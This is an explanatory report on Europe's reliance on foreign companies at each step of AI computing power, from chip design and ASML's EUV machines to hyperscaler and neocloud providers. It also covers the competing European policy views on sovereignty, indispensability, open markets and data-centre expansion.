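# Europe's dependence on others for AI computing power, from ASML's lithography machines to Nebius's cloud

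## How AI computing power reaches Europe and who controls each step

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised processors, and Europe makes almost none of them. European companies, universities and ministries usually train or use large AI models on chips designed by an American company, made in a Taiwanese factory and rented out by an American cloud company. The Taiwanese factory in turn depends on ASML, a company in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, which is the only maker of the machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips.

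European politicians treat this dependence as a question of technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to keep using key technologies, and to make decisions about them, without another state's permission. The EU's Joint Research Centre describes digital sovereignty in softer terms, as "strategic independence in the digital domain while remaining open and connected", according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Much of the European argument is about how far Europe can be independent while staying open and connected.

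A chip is a small piece of silicon that can hold billions of microscopic switches called transistors. An AI chip is a processor used to train AI models (fit them to data) and to run them afterwards. Both tasks consist largely of huge numbers of simple multiplications. The most common kind of AI chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, originally developed for video games. Because AI chips differ so much in performance, analysts usually convert their numbers into "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, for instance, compares each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of the H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

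### The path of one chip

Nvidia's B300, a processor from the generation after the H100, is a good example of how an AI chip reaches a data centre near a city such as Frankfurt.

AI computing power begins with chip design, and the largest designer is Nvidia, in California. It owns no chip factory, so other companies make its processors, which it sells with the software programmers use to run models on them. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Its strongest rival is Google, which designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with the American company Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which together had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. AMD, also American, is further behind. Nvidia therefore has competition,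 but a European buyer who switches to Google or AMD still depends on an American company. The main non-American alternative is China's Huawei, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Nvidia's engineers rely on software to design chips with some 200 billion transistors, and three companies sell most of it: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which belongs to the German group Siemens but has its headquarters in Oregon. When Washington restricted sales of design software to China for some weeks in 2025, the restriction covered all three companies, despite Siemens EDA's German ownership.

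The next step is lithography, which uses light to print the circuit's pattern onto a wafer, a thin silicon disc. For the finest layers, the factory needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Unlike everything else on the path, these machines never become part of the product. Each is installed in the factory once and then prints wafers for years.

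The factory, or fab, belongs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes chips to other companies' designs. The two generations of chip technology that matter most for AI are the 5-nanometre class, which includes the B300, and the more advanced 3-nanometre class. (The numbers are more names than measurements.) According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's 3-nanometre-class capacity. Samsung and Intel also run advanced fabs, and TSMC has begun to make Nvidia wafers in Arizona.

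AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory so that their processors spend less time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes this memory as stacks of chips that sit right beside the processor and supply its computing cores with data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea dominate the business. An anonymous analysis on closelooknet (2026) puts their joint share at about 88%, which is at least plausible, since the American company Micron is the only other large producer.

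Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks on one base. TSMC does most of this too, using a method with the trade name CoWoS, and another Taiwanese company, ASE, does some. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), so Epoch AI uses customs records to trace where they go next. Chips made in Arizona still depend on Taiwan if their wafers must be sent there for packaging.

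Advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging are also the main limits on how many AI chips the world can make. Epoch AI found that all three have been in tight supply since 2023. European buyers therefore need a place in the queue as well as money, and the customers who order earliest and in the largest volumes are mostly American.

Server makers then mount the finished chips on boards with ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. Among the largest are Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan and Dell and Supermicro of the United States. The servers go to a data centre, a building with a heavy-duty power supply, cooling and fast network lines. At this step European authorities first get a say over where the chips operate, because they decide on the land, the building permit and the grid connection. The building may belong to the cloud company or to a landlord. Two of the biggest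 landlords, Equinix and Digital Realty, are American.

In the last step, customers contract with a cloud provider for computing resources, which they use over a network on demand. European Parliament Research follows the EU's cybersecurity agency in sorting cloud services by what the customer gets: bare infrastructure such as virtual computers, a platform of tools for building and running applications, or a finished application such as office software. AI developers typically rent infrastructure, while a civil servant who uses a chatbot gets an application and may not know whose chips it runs on. Small models can run on an ordinary computer, but a company that wanted to train a large one without the cloud would have to buy and maintain its own machines.

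The two kinds of cloud company that matter here are hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the very large general providers, above all Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds are newer, far smaller and mainly rent out AI chips; the glossary in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* describes them as specialists in GPU capacity. Epoch AI also counts Meta and Oracle as hyperscalers, and the Epoch AI overview estimates that these five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

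The table lists the main suppliers and the states whose laws bind them. American law usually applies to a non-American company because the company uses American parts, software or technology. This does not mean that the US government restricts every sale.

| Step | Main suppliers | Country of the supplier | Whose law binds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia; Google with Broadcom; AMD | United States | United States |
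| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence; Siemens EDA | United States; Germany (run from the US) | United States; also Germany and the EU for Siemens |
| Lithography (EUV) | ASML | Netherlands | Netherlands and EU; United States for some sales |
| Fab | TSMC | Taiwan | Taiwan; United States for some sales |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States | South Korea; United States |
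| Packaging | TSMC, ASE | Taiwan | Taiwan; United States for some sales |
| Server | Foxconn, Quanta; Dell, Supermicro | Taiwan; United States | The maker's state; United States for the chips inside |
| Data centre in the EU | Hyperscalers; Equinix, Digital Realty; European operators | United States; EU countries | EU and the host country; also the owner's home state |
| Cloud contract | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; SAP, Deutsche Telekom; neoclouds | United States; Germany; various | EU; also the provider's home state |

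Several of these steps are chokepoints because they have so few suppliers that whoever controls the step can stop the rest of the chain. A more detailed map would show more. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity, and finds that a third of them appear in none of the 117 policy documents it reviews.

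### Dependence on supply, law, ownership and money

Liu and Turobov record separately where a company has its headquarters and where the work takes place, and these often differ. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnam hosts four, but its companies hold only one. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its work is enough by itself to give a government control.

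Europe can depend on others in four ways: supply, where someone abroad must ship a product before Europeans can use it; law, where a foreign state can forbid the transaction; ownership, where a foreign company runs the operation; and money, where foreign customers or investors pay for it. A company can be heavily dependent in one of these ways and independent in another.

Deutsche Telekom, a German company, runs its own AI cloud in Munich, so its customers don't depend on a foreign owner. But the cloud depends on Nvidia to supply its chips. If deliveries stopped, the installed chips would keep working, and the damage would build up gradually as parts failed and competitors moved to newer generations.

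ASML's place in the market is secure because no other company sells EUV machines. The company is managed from the Netherlands, but both Dutch and American export controls restrict its sales. These laws require a government licence before a product, part or service goes to a given country or customer. Some of the American controls are extraterritorial, meaning they apply to goods that foreign companies make and sell outside the United States, and such rules can suddenly close a market.

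Suppose a Frankfurt bank rents AI computing power from Microsoft in a German data centre. The chips have already arrived and the bank pays from its own earnings, but it does not control the machines. Microsoft operates them and must obey American law as well as German. Foreign ownership tends to bring a provider under foreign law, though ASML's case shows that foreign law can also apply to a company that is not foreign-owned. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) rests partly on the worry that foreign laws may compel a provider to hand over data, or that a decision made outside Europe may interrupt the service. Keeping the servers in Europe removes neither risk, so the proposal, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech summarises it, tests where a cloud service is located and who controls its provider separately.

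Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, is an example of control through money. It runs its own data centres, so its European customers do not depend on an American operator. But American technology companies buy much of its capacity. Their contracts help pay for its growth, and the computing power they reserve is not available to anyone in Europe.

Reducing one of these kinds of dependence can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. If a European state pays a European company to fill a new data centre with Nvidia chips, Europe relies less on foreign owners but needs more chips from Taiwan.

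### Europe's position in numbers

According to the European Commission, EU providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not changed since. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), which has the newest market figures available, gives the same percentages and puts the share still around 15% in a market that had reached €61 billion in 2024. Because the percentages are identical, both sources probably use the same estimate, so they don't independently confirm each other.

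European cloud providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the European cloud market grew sixfold, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google took most of the growth. Those three now hold about 70% of the market. The largest European providers, the software company SAP and Deutsche Telekom, hold 2% each. These figures cover all cloud services, including storage and office software, so they are only a rough guide to who controls AI computing.

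EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) has the latest estimate, based on data from November 2026. It puts the EU at 5.1% of the world's AI computing power, against 72% for the United States, 9.9% for China and 1.2% for the United Kingdom. The United States has 19 times as much per person as the EU. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario exercise, also starts from roughly 5%, and adds that analysts put Europe at 6 to 7% in early 2025. That would mean the share has fallen, but the estimates come from different people, so the drop may partly reflect different methods.

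Even 5% probably overstates Europe's position. The tracker's numbers for the United States and China match those Epoch AI published in October 2026, and Epoch counts chips in the country where they end up, regardless of who owns them. If the EU figure comes from the same data, it includes the chips that Microsoft and Google have installed in Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany. The share under European ownership must then be smaller, but there seems to be no good public estimate of it.

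*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, puts operational capacity at the beginning of 2026 at about 123,000 H100-equivalents in Europe and roughly 1.4 million in America. The tracker's per-head figure implies a much higher number for Europe, roughly 1.4 million in the EU alone. The RAND study must cover a far narrower set of machines, since Stanford HAI puts the world total at more than 17 million H100-equivalents. The absolute numbers from the two counts should not be combined, but their ratios agree fairly well. Europe has about 9% of the American level in RAND's count, and the EU has about 7% in the tracker's, or nearly 9% with the United Kingdom added.

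Europe trails the United States less in data centres than in AI chips. According to EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute, the EU has 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and the United States has 39. That puts the EU at 31% of the American level, several times its percentage for AI chips. Much of the equipment in European data centres is evidently for ordinary computing. New data centres will not close the gap unless they are filled with AI chips, which are scarce and expensive.

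*ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race* (Zafar, 2026) reports a June 2026 Bloomberg interview in which Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said that the United States buys 80% of all advanced chips and that Europe is "possibly quite behind". The customs data show a similar share. According to 何, 78% of new AI computing power went to the United States in the first half of 2026, up from an average of 72% since 2022. The two figures need not agree exactly, because Fouquet was speaking of purchases of advanced chips, while Epoch AI measures the computing power of AI chips located in the United States. The rise suggests that the American lead is still growing.

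The man who gave that warning runs ASML, a European company that the whole AI boom needs. Europe is vulnerable to chokepoints that others control, but through ASML it also holds one. Dutch machinery output in September 2026 was 43% higher than a year earlier, which The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026) links to ASML's success. The trade insurer Atradius ranks the Netherlands, with some 18 million people, as the world's eleventh-largest exporter of goods that AI depends on.

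Europe earns mostly revenue, jobs and technical knowledge from this position. ASML sells its machines to fabs, the fabs sell their output to Nvidia and its rivals, and those companies deliver to whoever has ordered the most. The sale of an ASML machine gives European buyers no claim on the chips made with it.

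## Four views of what Europe should do

People who work on European technology policy mostly agree that Europe depends on others for AI computing power. They disagree about which part of that dependence is dangerous and how much Europe should spend to reduce it. Some want Europe to build computing capacity that Europeans own and control. Others would rather strengthen the few things that the rest of the world has to buy from Europe, above all ASML's machines, and use them to bargain. A third camp wants open markets and close ties with the United States, and a smaller group doubts that Europe should be racing to build large data centres at all. Many people hold parts of more than one view.

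Nearly all of them talk about sovereignty, but they mean different things by it. The EU officially defines technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies, infrastructure, services and data, while diversifying its suppliers and resisting foreign interference. The definition comes from the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy*, published on 3 June 2026 with a package of proposed laws and strategies. The Commission lists four requirements: European capacity at every step of the digital supply chain, secure supplies that do not depend on one or two foreign companies, control over critical data, and leadership in setting technical standards. The first requires making things in Europe, but the second can also be met by buying from a wider range of foreign companies, so the definition leaves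 open how much Europe should do for itself.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre uses a definition of digital sovereignty that combines independence with openness. It divides the idea into people's rights and skills, competitive markets, secure infrastructure and data, and legitimate governance, so chips and data centres are only a part of it. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), the main legal text in the package, uses the word "sovereignty" 72 times without defining it, according to *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* (Szczepanski, 2026).

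### Build capacity that Europeans own and control

The Commission's package is the fullest statement of the case for European capacity. Besides CADA it contains a second Chips Act, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for digital technology in the energy system. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Europe relies on non-EU suppliers for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.
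2. Foreign governments increasingly exploit such dependence through export controls, sanctions and limits on investment.
3. Trade with more partners lowers the risk, but a few foreign companies dominate several of these markets and their customers find it hard to leave.
4. European companies struggle to grow into real alternatives, because they lack customers at home and investors who will take large risks.
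5. The EU should therefore support European suppliers and create demand for what they make, all the way from chips to cloud services.

The 80% comes from a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026) gives the same figure and adds that the imports come mainly from the United States. This very broad figure shows how much Europe buys abroad, but not how badly Europe would suffer if a particular supplier stopped delivering.

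The argument depends more on the claim that foreign governments will exploit their position. For chips, the European Commission points to the shortages after the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. In cloud computing, the worries are foreign access to data and a "kill switch", an order from Washington to stop a service. The Centre for European Reform's *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (2026) says the official justification for CADA is that nothing less would reduce these two risks enough. CADA would create four grades of protection from control by non-EU states, called Union assurance levels, and governments would have to work out which grade each use needs.

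The Commission applies the same reasoning to AI gigafactories, planned EU-backed data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It wants them to be "immune to foreign interference", with all data and management under EU jurisdiction. European ownership and law could achieve some of that, but most of the chips would still come from abroad.

European cloud companies like the direction and want the Commission to go further. CISPE, one of their trade bodies, welcomed the two strictest grades but complained in *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026) that a public authority would not have to check whether a European service exists before paying a foreign-controlled provider. It wants a duty to check, which it distinguishes from a duty to prefer European services. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, wants a preference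 for European suppliers. It puts EU providers' share of their home market at less than 13%, a little below Synergy Research Group's estimate, and argues that public buyers could rebalance the market. Its other main proposal is federation, in which European providers would connect their services through open standards until they could together offer a complete alternative.

EuroStack, a campaign for European digital infrastructure led by the competition expert Cristina Caffarra, favours a stricter filter for public cloud contracts. Euractiv reported that the campaign proposed a "sequential, gated approach", with EU jurisdiction as a pass-or-fail test. A provider under American jurisdiction would fail before anyone compared prices or features.

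Members of CISPE and DIGITAL SME would win some of the contracts that such rules took away from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. This commercial interest helps explain why procurement is so prominent in their demands.

This camp most fears that a decision in a foreign capital could stop a service Europe cannot do without, and it accepts a large bill to prevent that. The Commission estimates that Europe needs an additional €120 billion for chips, around €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and another €100 billion for cloud and AI projects, including the gigafactories. Quality could also suffer. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that companies sheltered from global competition may become uncompetitive even if they grow large within Europe. RUSI nevertheless sees the package as a sign that Brussels now thinks dependence costs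 more than action.

Supporters of European capacity argue that good security and a friendly government do not make a foreign provider safe enough, because the provider is still subject to the law of its home state and friendly governments change. The Commission wants to cooperate with trusted partners, but it also says that Europe cannot safeguard its economic security without enough capacity of its own.

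### Strengthen what others need from Europe and bargain with it

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, agree that states use supply chains as weapons, but they don't think Europe can escape this by making everything itself. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), published three weeks before the Commission's package, calls for "sovereignty through indispensability", which means Europe should control inputs, skills or chokepoints "that other players cannot route around".

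This argument starts from the premise that a leading-edge fab is out of Europe's reach. It would need enormous capital, a dense network of suppliers like the one Asia took decades to develop, and practical knowledge that few engineers have and that Taiwan and South Korea have little reason to share. European customers might also refuse to pay the higher price of European chips. Poitiers and Schenk conclude from the Nexperia case that a fab would also cover only one step of the chain. Nexperia made the wafers in Hamburg, but China still had leverage because the company shipped them to Dongguan for cutting and packaging. When Beijing blocked the finished chips, the European car industry panicked and the Dutch government suspended its intervention in the company.

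If Europe can't make everything it needs, it has to find another source of security. Bruegel describes three ways in which being indispensable to others could help. First, other powers need European cooperation for some of their plans, as Washington needs the Dutch to keep lithography machines out of China. Second, Europe can credibly threaten to retaliate if someone cuts off its supplies. Third, countries that need European inputs have a commercial interest in keeping Europe stable and supplied.

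Some of these mechanisms require much more of European governments than others. TSMC needs ASML's machines, so it has an interest in a stable Netherlands whatever politicians in Brussels do. A threat of retaliation works only if someone in Europe has the authority to carry it out and foreign governments believe they would.

*Securing chip access through strategic indispensability*, a submission to the Commission from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues that Europe's chip supply now faces deliberate threats as well as accidents. European governments designed the 2023 Chips Act for accidents such as pandemics, droughts and factory fires. Since then, the Biden administration drew up limits on AI chip exports that applied even to many allies, though Washington has withdrawn them, and a proposed American law, the GAIN Act, would make US companies serve American buyers first.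 A European fab would secure only the kinds of chip it makes. The think tank argues that if the whole chip industry depends on Europe, Europe has some protection for its supply of every kind.

The Centre for Future Generations also objects to the cost of the 2023 Chips Act's target, which was to raise the EU's share of world chip production from about 10% to 20% by 2030. It cites ASML estimates that this would take more than €250 billion, and a Commission forecast that the EU will reach only 11.7%. The Centre would drop the target and spend the money more selectively, first on protecting ASML, its German suppliers Zeiss (optics) and TRUMPF (lasers), and imec, a research centre in Belgium. It would also back technologies that may become chokepoints later, such as advanced packaging and chips that move data with light. Encompass's *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond* similarly proposes that publicly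 funded projects should extend a European chokepoint, build a plausible new one or weaken a foreign one.

Both think tanks oppose a general attempt to copy the supply chain, but neither wants to leave all production to others. The Centre for Future Generations would support European car chips and chips that run finished AI models in devices, where it thinks European companies can compete. *Challenges to Chokepoints* distinguishes "full stack" strategies, which aim for autonomy, from "chokepoint" strategies, which aim to make a country indispensable. It adds that a country that brings AI computing home still needs foreign hardware and maintenance.

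The idea also appeals to people who want good relations with Washington. Riedenstein argues in *Europe's Tech Still Packs a Punch* that stronger European positions in lithography and chemicals may remind Americans that they depend on Europe too.

Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, agrees that Europe should build on its strengths, but he is much less keen on government direction. The Commission's package included emergency powers to direct chip supplies during shortages. In the Financial Times' *ASML chief warns EU against directing chip supplies*, Fouquet responded that Europe can hardly intervene in a supply chain it does not have. He likewise said of proposals to "buy European" that "you have got to have something to buy from."

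He wants Europe to build "as many champions as possible" and to bring its share of the chip business closer to its 18% share of the world economy. He argues that companies tend to settle near their customers, and ASML makes about 1% of its sales in Europe and 80% in Asia. He says it takes about four years to build a factory in Europe, mostly because of planning rules and permits. He thinks governments should remove such obstacles and make capital easier to obtain, and leave the rest to companies. ASML has invested in Zeiss and in the French AI developer Mistral.

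Techzine's *ASML supports EU cloud plans but warns against bureaucracy* reports that Fouquet welcomed the Commission package's measures to create demand. But he objects to Commission officials steering or monitoring projects that he thinks companies should propose, according to Sterling's *ASML CEO says EU Commission should not try to direct 'strategic projects'*. A month earlier, he and the heads of Airbus, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens had signed an opinion piece, which ASML (2026) republished. They asked for simpler digital rules, easier mergers and public support for flagship projects, and argued that wealth and resilience come from creating and controlling intellectual property.

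All seven companies would gain from lighter rules and easier mergers, so they have an interest in recommending them. ASML also has reason to be wary of the think tanks' plan, because it would lose sales if Europe used its machines as a bargaining tool. China alone accounted for a third of its sales in 2025. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s invisible hand in the chip race* reports that ASML and imec are uneasy about becoming geopolitical tools. *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US* (van Gerven, 2025) quotes Fouquet as saying that Europe must "decide for itself what it wants", but resisting American restrictions on ASML is a different policy from imposing European ones.

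People who favour indispensability reject the idea that safety requires production at home. They fear that Europe will spread its limited money over copies of other countries' industries and end up with nothing that others need. Under their approach, Europeans would keep buying Taiwanese chips and renting American clouds, perhaps for good, and governments would have to be ready for a trade fight.

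### Keep markets open and stay close to allies

CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of an international association of technology companies, attacked CADA on the day it appeared. Its *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) supports the Commission's aim of tripling data-centre capacity but says Europe should do this by attracting investment, including from abroad. It argues that customers want secure, reliable and affordable services, and that an auditor can test security wherever a provider has its headquarters. It says that excluding providers because of their ownership would leave customers with fewer and possibly worse products and slow their adoption of AI. CCIA Europe would therefore replace the rules on origin with "verifiable technical security criteria".

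Five days later the association wrote to EU ministers together with business groups from Australia, Canada and Japan. CCIA's *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026) objects to requirements that depend on a supplier's ownership or on the foreign laws that apply to it. The other signatures make the letter harder to dismiss as American lobbying. The Commission says it wants to diversify with help from trusted partners, and rules against foreign ownership could hurt companies from those countries. CADA has a procedure for partner countries to qualify, but CCIA Europe calls its standard impossible to meet.

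American business groups differ in how far they accept concerns about dependence. *Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026), from the American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union (AmCham EU), grants that worries about overdependence and interrupted services are legitimate. But it calls a rule about origin "too blunt" and would define sovereignty by results, such as reliable technology, customer choice and safeguards against interference. Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, question the Commission's assumption that technological dependence makes a country vulnerable. They think the Commission confuses control over a system with the location of its supplier's head office.

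These groups speak for companies that could lose European contracts. AmCham EU says that American technology companies and their suppliers supported €1.0 trillion of EU output in the past year, or 5.4% of the total. The figure shows how large the American presence is, but gives little indication of how much of it CADA would put at risk. Some European businesses have similar worries. The German internet industry's association, eco (2026), warned that digital sovereignty must not turn into "digital protectionism".

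Atlanticist analysts, who want Europe and the United States to remain close allies, make a more political argument. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership*, Sharinee Jagtiani and Dylan Welch point out that each side depends on the other. American chip designs need Dutch lithography and German lasers, and American mobile networks rely heavily on Ericsson and Nokia. If the two sides split, each would spend money recreating what the other already has. Jagtiani and Welch mention a possible cost to Europe of more than €4 trillion. That is almost ten times the sums the Commission lists for chips, data centres, cloud and AI, so it is presumably the cost of a much more complete separation than the Commission proposes.

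Jagtiani and Welch also say that most large-scale substitutes for American technology that are practical in the short term are Chinese, and they regard Chinese suppliers as a much greater danger. American companies can take their government to court, and Microsoft has said it would do so if Washington ordered it to suspend its European cloud services. Chinese companies have a legal duty to help their country's intelligence services and hardly any way to object. Jagtiani and Welch acknowledge that American sanctions cut International Criminal Court judges off from email and other American services, and they cite a poll in which only 16% of Europeans called the United States a reliable ally. They propose "managed interdependence", in which governments decide which technologies need sovereign control, which can come from trusted partners and which are easy to replace.

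European governments already do some of this. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, in the same month as the sovereignty package (SEMI Europe, *EU Policy Brief*, 2026).

Many in Washington think allies should limit sales of chipmaking machines to China as strictly as the United States does. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), by Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS, a Washington security think tank, explains why. AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while the machines that make them determine what China can produce for much longer. China still cannot make advanced chips at scale, but it can buy older lithography machines that are good enough for AI chips, and ASML and others continue to service the machines it already has. Controls work only if all the supplier countries act together, and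 none wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. Egan and Nie conclude that someone has to force them to act together. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give allies 150 days to align their rules before Washington applied its own controls to their companies' products.

Critics usually object that such controls push China to develop its own machines. Egan and Nie reply that Chinese engineers already learn from the foreign machines they buy and from the technicians who service them. They expect booming demand for AI chips elsewhere to partly offset the lost Chinese revenue. They also admit that the allies can fairly complain that Washington asks them to give up sales while American companies may still sell some AI chips to China. They want Washington to tighten its rules on those chip sales too.

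The bill's sponsors give both security and commercial reasons for it. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026), Senator Pete Ricketts complains that the gap between American and allied rules "puts American companies last". American toolmakers already face the stricter limits and would benefit if their foreign competitors faced them too.

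Not every Atlanticist supports this. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) argues that European governments do not share Washington's wish to hold back Chinese AI, and that the EU even benefits when Chinese developers compete with American ones. If Washington forced ASML to stop servicing machines in China, Beijing might well retaliate against the Netherlands. Reiners still thinks a deal is possible in which Europe takes firmer steps to reduce its dependence on China. CSIS, another Washington think tank, calls the bill's plan to align allied controls "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous" in *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

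The MATCH Act makes it harder to argue that Europe should not worry about American jurisdiction. CCIA Europe asks the EU to ignore where a supplier has its headquarters, while members of Congress propose to restrict a Dutch company because its machines contain American technology. The two groups have different aims, and someone can consistently support open cloud markets and oppose the bill. Still, the bill gives the Commission an example of the foreign interference it is talking about.

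The business groups' greatest fear is that Europe will cut itself off from the best technology. The Atlanticists fear that a divided West will lose to China. Both accept that Europe would remain exposed to decisions in Washington, and supporters of the MATCH Act would also accept lost sales in China and possible Chinese retaliation. All of them reject the idea that depending on an ally is as dangerous as depending on a rival.

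### Question the race for scale

The Commission and CCIA Europe disagree about who should own Europe's new data centres, but both want many more of them. Jean Cattan, who writes on digital policy, thinks the Commission took its goal from the companies it is trying to become independent of. *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (Cattan, 2026) traces the phrase "AI first" to a 2016 letter by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The phrase now appears in CADA, under which new support centres are to speed up the use of AI by small companies and public bodies "in line with the 'AI first' principle".

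Cattan sees a precedent in Google's earlier "mobile first" strategy. Google's Android phone software was open source, yet Google used it to close off the market, as an EU court recognised in 2022. He concludes that Europe is about to fall into the same trap. The comparison shows that a dominant company can profit from a change it promotes to everyone, but it does not prove that a public authority with the same slogan must become that company's customer.

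The practical part of the case is stronger. Large data centres need land, water and grid connections, which homes and other industries also need. If governments approve data centres as fast as possible, ordinary people bear much of the burden and may turn against the whole programme. Cattan therefore wants conditions, and he praises a draft report by the two members of the European Parliament in charge of CADA, who would promote AI only where it is "demonstrably suitable, secure and proportionate" to users' needs. Their draft would make national AI strategies take account of spare grid capacity and local water supplies, let residents take part before a government designates a site, and give European companies effective access to land and infrastructure.

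He supports this with a YouGov poll from December 2026 in France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Poland, Ireland and the United Kingdom. In each country most respondents put homes and affordable energy ahead of data centres. Between 74% and 87% wanted local communities to vote on whether data centres are built, and 60% to 80% wanted limits on Big Tech's ownership of them. The campaign group People vs Big Tech commissioned the poll, and people asked to choose between homes and data centres are bound to favour homes. But the wish for a local say is probably real, since the majorities are so large.

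Cattan supports sovereignty. He likes the draft report partly because it closes loopholes in CADA's protection against foreign control, and he would put stricter requirements on private companies as well as public bodies. He also cites a second poll, by FocalData, which found that many Europeans want technological sovereignty and trust domestic companies more. The two members of parliament hold a milder version of his view. They describe their draft as balancing the urgent need to build capacity with the need for public acceptance.

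It also matters who pays for the data centres. *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), a short note by the European digital-policy organisation Open Future, points out that the Commission's headline sums are mostly targets for money it hopes to mobilise, with public funds serving as an "anchor" to draw in private capital. Open Future does not attack the plan, but sceptics could worry that the new computing power will go to Big Tech, because private investors will want to build for whoever pays most, and many of Nebius's big customers are American technology companies.

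Critics of the race for scale fear that Europe will spend scarce electricity and public money on an industry whose profits go elsewhere. They accept slower construction, and perhaps a still smaller European share of the world's AI computing power, in return for more control over what gets built. They do not consider this share the right measure of success. The Commission replies that too little data-centre capacity would prevent Europeans from adopting AI.

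### Five disputed questions

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much a society should pay for independence or whether homes should come before data centres. But each camp also relies on factual claims that the others dispute.

1. **How durable is ASML's position, and could Europe use it?** The case for indispensability needs a good answer to both parts. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, objects that ASML's customers are in Asia and America, that key parts of its technology are American and that national governments, not the EU, decide on export controls. guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, is sympathetic to the idea but warns that using the chokepoint might erode it.

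2. **Can Europe make its own AI chips?** The Commission wants European capacity at every step, including advanced chips. Poitiers and Schenk consider leading-edge production in the EU unrealistic in the near future. A European company might still design AI chips and have TSMC make them, which would reduce dependence on Nvidia but not on Taiwan.

3. **How likely is it that the United States would cut Europe off?** Jagtiani and Welch expect courts and commercial interests to restrain Washington. Casteels points to June 2026, when the US government ordered the American AI developer Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its most advanced models, and Europeans lost them for nearly three weeks. The answer may differ for chips that Europeans have already installed.

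4. **Does European ownership help?** European cloud companies say it does, because it keeps foreign governments away from the service. American business groups say that technical safeguards matter more. Nebius is a useful test of both claims.

5. **Can law and public money change the market?** The Commission hopes that public contracts and subsidies will help European providers grow. Fouquet doubts that officials can pick the right projects, and RUSI worries about protected companies that never learn to compete. Even if the money does produce more data centres, it remains open whether Europeans will be the ones who use them.

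## Why only ASML makes EUV machines, and how long that may last

The plan to make Europe indispensable relies mainly on ASML, so its success depends heavily on how hard ASML's machines are to copy. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but chips made with EUV light did not go on sale until almost two decades later, in large part because of the physics involved.

### How an EUV machine prints a chip

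All lithography machines do roughly the same job. A fab coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film. The machine shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and its optics project a shrunken image of that pattern onto the film. Developing the film uncovers parts of the wafer, which the fab etches away before starting again with the next layer. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months and hundreds of steps, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report for 2025.

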